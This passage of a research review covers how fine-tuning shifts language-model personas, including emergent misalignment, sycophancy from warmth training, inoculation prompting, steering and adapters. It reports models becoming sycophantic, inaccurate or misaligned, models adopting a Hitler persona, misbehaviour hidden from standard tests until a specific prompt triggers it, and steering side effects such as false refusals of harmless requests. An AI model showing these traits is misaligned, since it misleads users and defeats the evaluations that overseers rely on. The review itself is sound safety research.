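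Separating two traits is harder when fine-tuning shifts the model's persona. Suppose an engineer finds directions for honesty and caution in the default assistant and makes them independent. After the persona shifts, those directions may no longer measure or control the two traits. Monitoring that uses them would then be least reliable when the model had moved furthest from its usual character. Sturgeon and colleagues had a similar problem and had to train a new truth probe for each fine-tuned model.

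Some internal representations seem to stay the same when the persona changes. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports a single preference vector in each of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B that tracks which tasks the model prefers, even when prompts change those preferences. But a preference is more abstract than assertiveness. The model could use one direction for "what this character wants" and still represent the character's manner differently for each persona.

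### Warmth, accuracy and sycophancy

Developers rarely train models on insecure code, but many deliberately make their models friendlier. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested what else this changes. The researchers took real conversations between people and language models and had the models' replies rewritten in a warmer style. In an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the rewriting instructions were to keep all factual details unchanged. The researchers then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

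The warm models made more mistakes on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The size of the difference depended on what else the user said:

| User's message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Expresses admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| States a wrong belief | 11.0 |
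| States a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The article's abstract gives a larger range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably reflects particular models and conditions, not these averages.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls to test what caused the warm models' mistakes. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 8.6 points on one of them. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. In the most informative control, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning in general does not explain the mistakes.

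Models probably learn the link between warmth and error from their training text. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often soften unwelcome truths to protect a relationship, so warm language and accommodating behaviour should occur together in that text. This would also explain why the errors increased most when the user was sad. Ogasawara and colleagues may have found the same link when they steered Llama 2 away from sycophancy and it also became less warm.

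The rewritten data could have contributed too. The instructions asked for replies that reassure users and validate their feelings, and such replies may correct the user less firmly even if they keep every fact. The cold replies were also more direct, so directness could matter as much as warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth.

Warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates, so caution, at least in the form of refusal, did not change with the other traits. The side effects of warmth training are therefore selective, unlike the broad changes in emergent misalignment.

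### What the rival explanations predict

The persona explanation has several competitors, and more than one of them could be right. Each makes predictions that researchers have begun to test, mostly on emergent misalignment:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Training strengthens an existing persona | The persona's features exist before fine-tuning, and blocking them prevents the broad change |
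| The broad change is easier to learn than the narrow one | Training finds the broad solution unless something penalises it |
| Training erodes earlier safety training | Models without safety training change less |
| Surface features of the data cause the change | Altering the length or format of replies, but not their meaning, alters the effect |

Nadaf's experiment, conducted in one model, supports both predictions of the persona explanation. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors for traits such as evil and sycophancy form within the first 0.22% of pretraining in OLMo-3, an open model, and that their directions persist. The structure therefore does not have to come from post-training, although Nadaf's subspace came from a model that had already been post-trained.

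But Nadaf could not reproduce the contrast that first suggested the explanation. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, while those trained on the same code presented as educational did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time. The expected difference appeared only in a finer measure, the direction of the first training step, and it was small. By that measure, ordinary friendly conversation pushed the model towards misaligned answers more strongly than insecure code did. Much of the effect of fine-tuning is evidently unrelated to the intent behind the data.

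If the persona explanation is right, bad advice in several fields should also be stronger evidence of a bad character than the same amount in one field. Nadaf spread a fixed quantity of bad training data over four fields, and the model gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% when the data all came from one field. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). A measure based on the probabilities of fixed answers showed a small but reliable effect.

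A second explanation is that training makes larger changes to the numbers that have more influence on the model's replies. Suppose training can adjust two numbers: g, which makes replies worse in every field, and m, which makes them worse only in medicine. If the total effect is 2g + m on medical replies and 2g on all others, each training step on medical data changes g twice as much as m. If both start at zero, g reaches 2 when m reaches 1. The effect on medical replies is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, and the effect on every other field is 4. Most of the change is general even though the data is purely medical, and the data has no examples from other fields to counteract it.

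Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that the general solution is easier to reach, judging by its efficiency and stability. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) then looked for a narrow solution in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning rate schedules. No schedule produced a model that learned the advice equally well and was clearly better behaved. They used one dataset and varied only the learning rate schedule, so a narrow solution could still exist. The result also fits the persona explanation, since an existing persona that affects many replies would give g its greater influence.

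*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) favours a third explanation, that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues tested this with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version given the same fine-tuning, which is hard to explain if the cause is a loss of safety training. Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with the pretrained model they came from. Scores on individual questions were only weakly correlated (about 0.3), and the overall levels usually differed. Erosion may contribute, but misaligned models have not simply reverted to their pretrained state.

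The evidence on surface features is mixed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but this effect depended largely on the length of the replies. When the researchers matched the lengths, further training could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. Length therefore explains the apparent recovery better than it explains the misalignment. Domingues and colleagues' controls also rule out the prompts as the main cause, though good and bad answers could still differ in style.

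The format of the training data may matter more than its content. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that activated the persona features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. Either the machine-written wording or the question-and-answer format could explain the difference. Machine-written wording is not necessary for misalignment, since Zhang and colleagues found that human-written chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site also caused it broadly, especially the answers readers had voted down.

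Training a model on bad answers to users' questions may change its other behaviours because those answers are examples of how the assistant replies. A page about a villain trains the model to predict a villain, which it can already do without behaving like one. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly, for example by comparing training on harmful advice given as the assistant's answer with training on the same advice quoted from someone else.

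Training does not always link traits. *Persona Cartography* trained small sets of added weights to raise openness or neuroticism in Llama-3.1-8B, and found that combining these sets could change the two traits relatively independently. Bhandari and colleagues could not separate the same two traits by steering the closely related Llama-3-8B.

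## Can training change one trait and leave the rest alone?

Fine-tuning data usually shows several traits at once, and a developer may want the model to learn only some of them. Filtering out every example with an unwanted trait would also remove much of the wanted behaviour if the two occur in the same replies. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train on mixed data and still control which traits the model keeps. Several of their methods give the model the unwanted trait during training and remove it afterwards.

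### Supplying the unwanted trait

Preventative steering, which Anthropic tested alongside its persona vectors, adds the vector for an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy, to the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. Training changes the weights only as much as is needed to match the example replies. If the vector already makes the model sycophantic enough to produce those replies, the weights should change little in that direction. When the developer removes the vector after training, the sycophancy should disappear too.

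Suppose the example replies have a sycophancy of 3 on some scale and the original model has 0. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the contribution of the weights, w, from 0 to 3. If a vector contributes α, training stops when

w + α = 3

With α = 2, the weights learn only 1, and this is the model's level of sycophancy after the vector is removed. With α = 4, training pushes the weights to −1, so the model ends up less sycophantic than it was before training.

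Anthropic tested this method on training data that would otherwise have made two models more evil, more sycophantic or more likely to invent facts. The method limited these changes and hardly affected scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Subtracting the vector after training also reduced the traits, but it could lower the MMLU score.

### Refusal changed more than hallucination

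An MMLU score says nothing about other traits. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, repeated the method on the same two models and a larger one, and added three tests of whether a model complies with harmful requests. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the researchers increased the steering strength, and the replies stayed coherent. The table shows what happened when they steered with the hallucination vector while training on data full of invented facts. Compliance is the success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests:

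| Model | Compliance, no steering | Compliance, strongest steering | Hallucination score, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The method was meant to reduce hallucination, but it mostly reduced compliance. Compliance fell by 39 to 85 points, while hallucination stayed high. Most of the fall came at moderate strengths, where hallucination scores were still above 96%.

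The training data offers a partial explanation. Without steering, Llama complied with 61% of harmful requests after training on the hallucination data, but only 8% after training on the sycophancy data. Training on the hallucination data seems to have made Llama less likely to refuse, and steering may have counteracted this. In terms of the equation above, if the hallucination vector also makes a model more compliant, adding it during training removes the pressure on the weights to learn compliance. Adding a large enough multiple of the vector could even leave the model more cautious than it was originally. Tang and colleagues report no compliance scores for the original models, so we can't tell whether steering restored their original caution or made them more cautious than before. They also tested only unsafe requests, so the steered models may have started refusing harmless ones too.

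Steering with the sycophancy vector had smaller effects on refusal, and their direction varied between tests. In Qwen2.5-14B, compliance on HarmBench stayed at 48%, the score on a second test fell from 67% to 61%, and compliance with the unsafe prompts in XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. A developer who ran only one of these tests could have concluded that the model was as safe as before, safer or less safe, depending on the test. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some smaller differences may be noise.

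### Asking for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting replaces the vector with an instruction. The developer adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training examples and leaves it out when people use the model. The developer hopes the model will learn to show the trait only when asked.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this with two traits that are easy to measure. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems where every answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt asked for capitals, the model later answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation 96% of the time. When the training prompt asked for Spanish, it later answered in capitalised English 75% of the time. The second result was fragile, falling to 35% when the researchers removed "Be concise" from the test prompt.

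They then tested the method on emergent misalignment from training on insecure code. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts nearly eliminated the broad misbehaviour in GPT-4.1, but the model still wrote insecure code. Nadaf's removal of a shared subspace had eliminated both behaviours, so inoculation separated them better. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* later reported a similarly large effect, with the rate of misaligned answers falling from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three 6.9-billion-parameter models.

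How this works is still uncertain. In a forum discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, one of the researchers involved suggests that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training can fit the data without strengthening a bad persona. That would correspond to an α above 3 in the earlier example.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to sycophancy. They trained Gemma 2B on maths conversations in which the user proposes a correct answer and the model praises the user and agrees. Most training prompts stating that the user was right made the model less likely to accept wrong answers later. Prompts that asked for praise reduced praise, but most left agreement unchanged or increased it. Vennemeyer and colleagues also found, in their steering experiments, that praise and agreement could change separately.

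Small differences in wording mattered a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". A model can also agree less without becoming more honest. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the maths test to rule out shortcuts and found that inoculated models rarely corrected the user's false claim.

### Suppressed traits can return

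A model that learns to show a trait only on request still has that trait in its weights, and a prompt may bring it out without explicitly asking for it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When a question used the same formatting instruction as those 90 answers, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" usually suppressed this almost completely. But putting that prompt back raised the rate to nearly 100%, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought back the persona in many replies. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, so the outcome is hard to predict.

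Diluting bad data with good data can hide a trait from standard tests in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.

The problem is smaller when the model writes its own training examples. An inoculated GPT-4.1 trained on its own wrong answers to trivia questions gave no misaligned answers under harmless variants of the inoculation prompt. With the exact prompt, it gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time, compared with 22% after training on another model's answers. Training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not reliably help.

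A prompt's wording only roughly predicts whether it will bring a trait back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a better predictor in Qwen2.5 models is how closely the activations before the reply resemble those during inoculated training. This correlation does not show that the similarity causes the behaviour to return.

The wanted trait can also become tied to the training prompt. Riché and Warncke found in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that varying the wording of the inoculation prompt helped the wanted trait carry over to ordinary use but also brought back more of the unwanted one. Inoculation may therefore seem more selective than it is because the model is tested under a different prompt from the one used in training.

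Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, propose a remedy that needs a few examples of the wanted trait without the unwanted one. They give these clean examples a variety of ordinary prompts and inoculate the rest. They also repeat the clean examples, which are 5% of the data, until they make up 25% of the training. In all six of their experiments, on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, the unwanted trait appeared less often than after standard inoculation when prompts did not ask for it. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted trait, but they still showed the unwanted one when asked.

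Each of those experiments tracked one wanted and one unwanted trait, such as giving historical context and giving dangerous sports advice. Dymkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that real data may contain many interacting behaviours. They also cite a case from Wichers and colleagues in which inoculating a model against playfulness made it harder for the model to learn empathy. The two traits may have been too closely linked for a prompt to suppress only one.

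### Adding a separate set of weights for each trait

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original weights fixed. In the usual design, called LoRA, the change to a weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices, B and A. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a product of rank 64, this takes about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A developer can scale two adapters and add them together:

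W' = W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

The numbers s₁ and s₂ control the strength of the two traits, and a negative value should reverse a trait. The researchers who combined adapters for openness and neuroticism trained ten adapters for Llama-3.1-8B, one to raise and one to lower each of the Big Five traits. Their instructions for the training data described a model that was high or low in one trait and did not vary in the others. Every adapter changed its own trait more than any other, though none of the five traits was fully independent. When they combined an adapter that lowered conscientiousness with one that raised extraversion, each trait ended up close to where its adapter alone had put it, but the effects on the other three traits were harder to predict.

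Adding weight changes does not simply add their effects. Suppose one adapter multiplies a signal by 1 + a at an early layer and another multiplies it by 1 + b at a later one. The result is

(1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab

Small adjustments should combine more predictably than large ones. If a and b are both 0.1, the extra term ab is only 0.01, but if both are 1, it is as large as either intended change. Llama's general knowledge also tended to decline when the combined strength of five adapters was more than about twice that of a single one.

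The adapters also changed caution. Raising agreeableness made the model less likely to comply with harmful requests disguised to get past its safeguards, but more likely to refuse harmless ones. Some of the leakage came from the training procedure itself. A control adapter, trained to leave all five traits alone, had almost as much effect as the agreeableness adapter on how often the model wrongly apologised after a mistaken objection.

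Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, combine adapters with inoculation. They first train an adapter on the unwanted trait alone, then keep it attached and fixed while they train a second adapter on the mixed data. Afterwards they discard the first adapter. This works even for behaviour that a prompt cannot produce. A safety-trained model refused to write hate speech when the inoculation prompt asked for it, so the prompt did not stop the model from learning hate speech from the data, but the inoculation adapter did.

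Across nine experiments, the basic version strongly suppressed unwanted traits, but the model also lost more of the wanted ones than it did with inoculation prompting. Versions with adjustable gates kept more of the wanted traits but suppressed the unwanted ones less. The uncertainties were wide, so the size of any advantage over older methods is unclear. Harmless prompts brought the unwanted trait back much less often than they did after inoculation prompting, perhaps because the developer has discarded the weights the trait was tied to.

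Riché and colleagues also tried a random adapter, which had almost no effect, and one trained on an unrelated trait, which somewhat reduced both the wanted and the unwanted trait. When a model is trained with any meaningful adapter attached, part of what it learns may depend on that adapter being present.

### Confining a trait to part of the network

Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing in 2024. It controls where in the network training stores what it learns. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies the change by a mask m that depends on the example:

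new weights = old weights − η (m × gradient)

Here the gradient gives the direction of change in each weight that would increase the error, η is the step size, and m has an entry of 1 or 0 for each weight. A developer could set aside a block of neurons and let examples of flattery change only that block. Deleting the block afterwards should remove the flattery. Tan and colleagues describe traits as "absorbed" into specific areas of the network, and suggest that inoculation may do something similar by tying a trait to a prompt instead of to an area of the network.

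Later methods have the same aim. Inoculation adapters put the unwanted trait in removable weights from the start. Seunghyun Lee and colleagues (2026) instead tied hazardous knowledge to a special token, then trained models to refuse hazardous questions unless the token was present.

Routing by example is easier for a subject such as virology than for a trait. The developer has to decide which examples may change which weights, but a single reply can be honest, cautious and warm at once. If that reply changed only the block of weights set aside for caution, some of the honesty would end up there too. Contrasting examples, such as honest replies that differ in caution, might help, but a developer with enough of them could probably also separate the traits with ordinary training.

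### What the tests measured

The methods look more or less selective depending on which other behaviours the researchers checked:

| Method | Did the target trait change? | What else did researchers measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Preventative steering | Only partly in the 2026 audit, especially for hallucination | General knowledge, coherence, three tests of refusal |
| Inoculation prompting | Yes by default, but some prompts bring it back | Knowledge, refusal, the wanted trait |
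| Inoculation with clean examples | Yes, with less leakage | The wanted trait, broad misalignment, maths, knowledge, following instructions |
| Inoculation adapters | Yes, at some cost to the wanted trait | The wanted trait, coherence, prompts that bring the trait back |
| Big Five adapters | Yes, in both directions | The other four traits, general ability, refusal, apologies |

Claims that a method has no side effects often rest on tests of general ability alone, which would have missed the change in refusal that the 2026 audit found. Even a test of refusal may be too narrow. Tan and colleagues found that inoculation made no statistically significant difference to harmful replies, and Wichers and colleagues found that it made two of six models more likely to misbehave when asked. None of these experiments measured nearly as many behaviours as the 67 that Ong and colleagues tracked for steering.

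### Should good traits stay linked?

Complete separation might not be desirable. If learning honesty also made a model more careful and less sycophantic, developers would need to train fewer traits directly. Riché and colleagues argue that developers rarely want to block all generalisation, since they want good behaviour to extend beyond the training examples. It is difficult to let a wanted trait generalise while preventing an unwanted one from doing so.

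Some evidence suggests that good behaviour spreads from one area to others. When Wang and colleagues retrained a misaligned model on good health advice, its misalignment nearly disappeared. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that their clean examples reduced broad misalignment as well as the specific harmful advice in the data.

Both results come from models that were learning or had just learned to misbehave, and good examples may do less for an ordinary model. Domingues and colleagues found that training on good answers hardly changed most kinds of misbehaviour, though several were probably already rare. Even deception, which started at a rate of 55%, would fall by only about 5 percentage points.

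Training a model to have a good or harmless trait can also give it bad ones. Training for warmth made models less accurate. Tan and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by training models to express unusual but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. A developer who relied on one good trait to bring others would have to check what else changed.

Partial control may be more useful than either fully separating traits or leaving the links between them alone. With the Big Five adapters, raising agreeableness alone reduced harmful compliance but increased false refusals. Raising conscientiousness as well kept most of the reduction and avoided most of the false refusals. The researchers could use one link between traits and offset another only because they could adjust agreeableness and conscientiousness at least somewhat separately.
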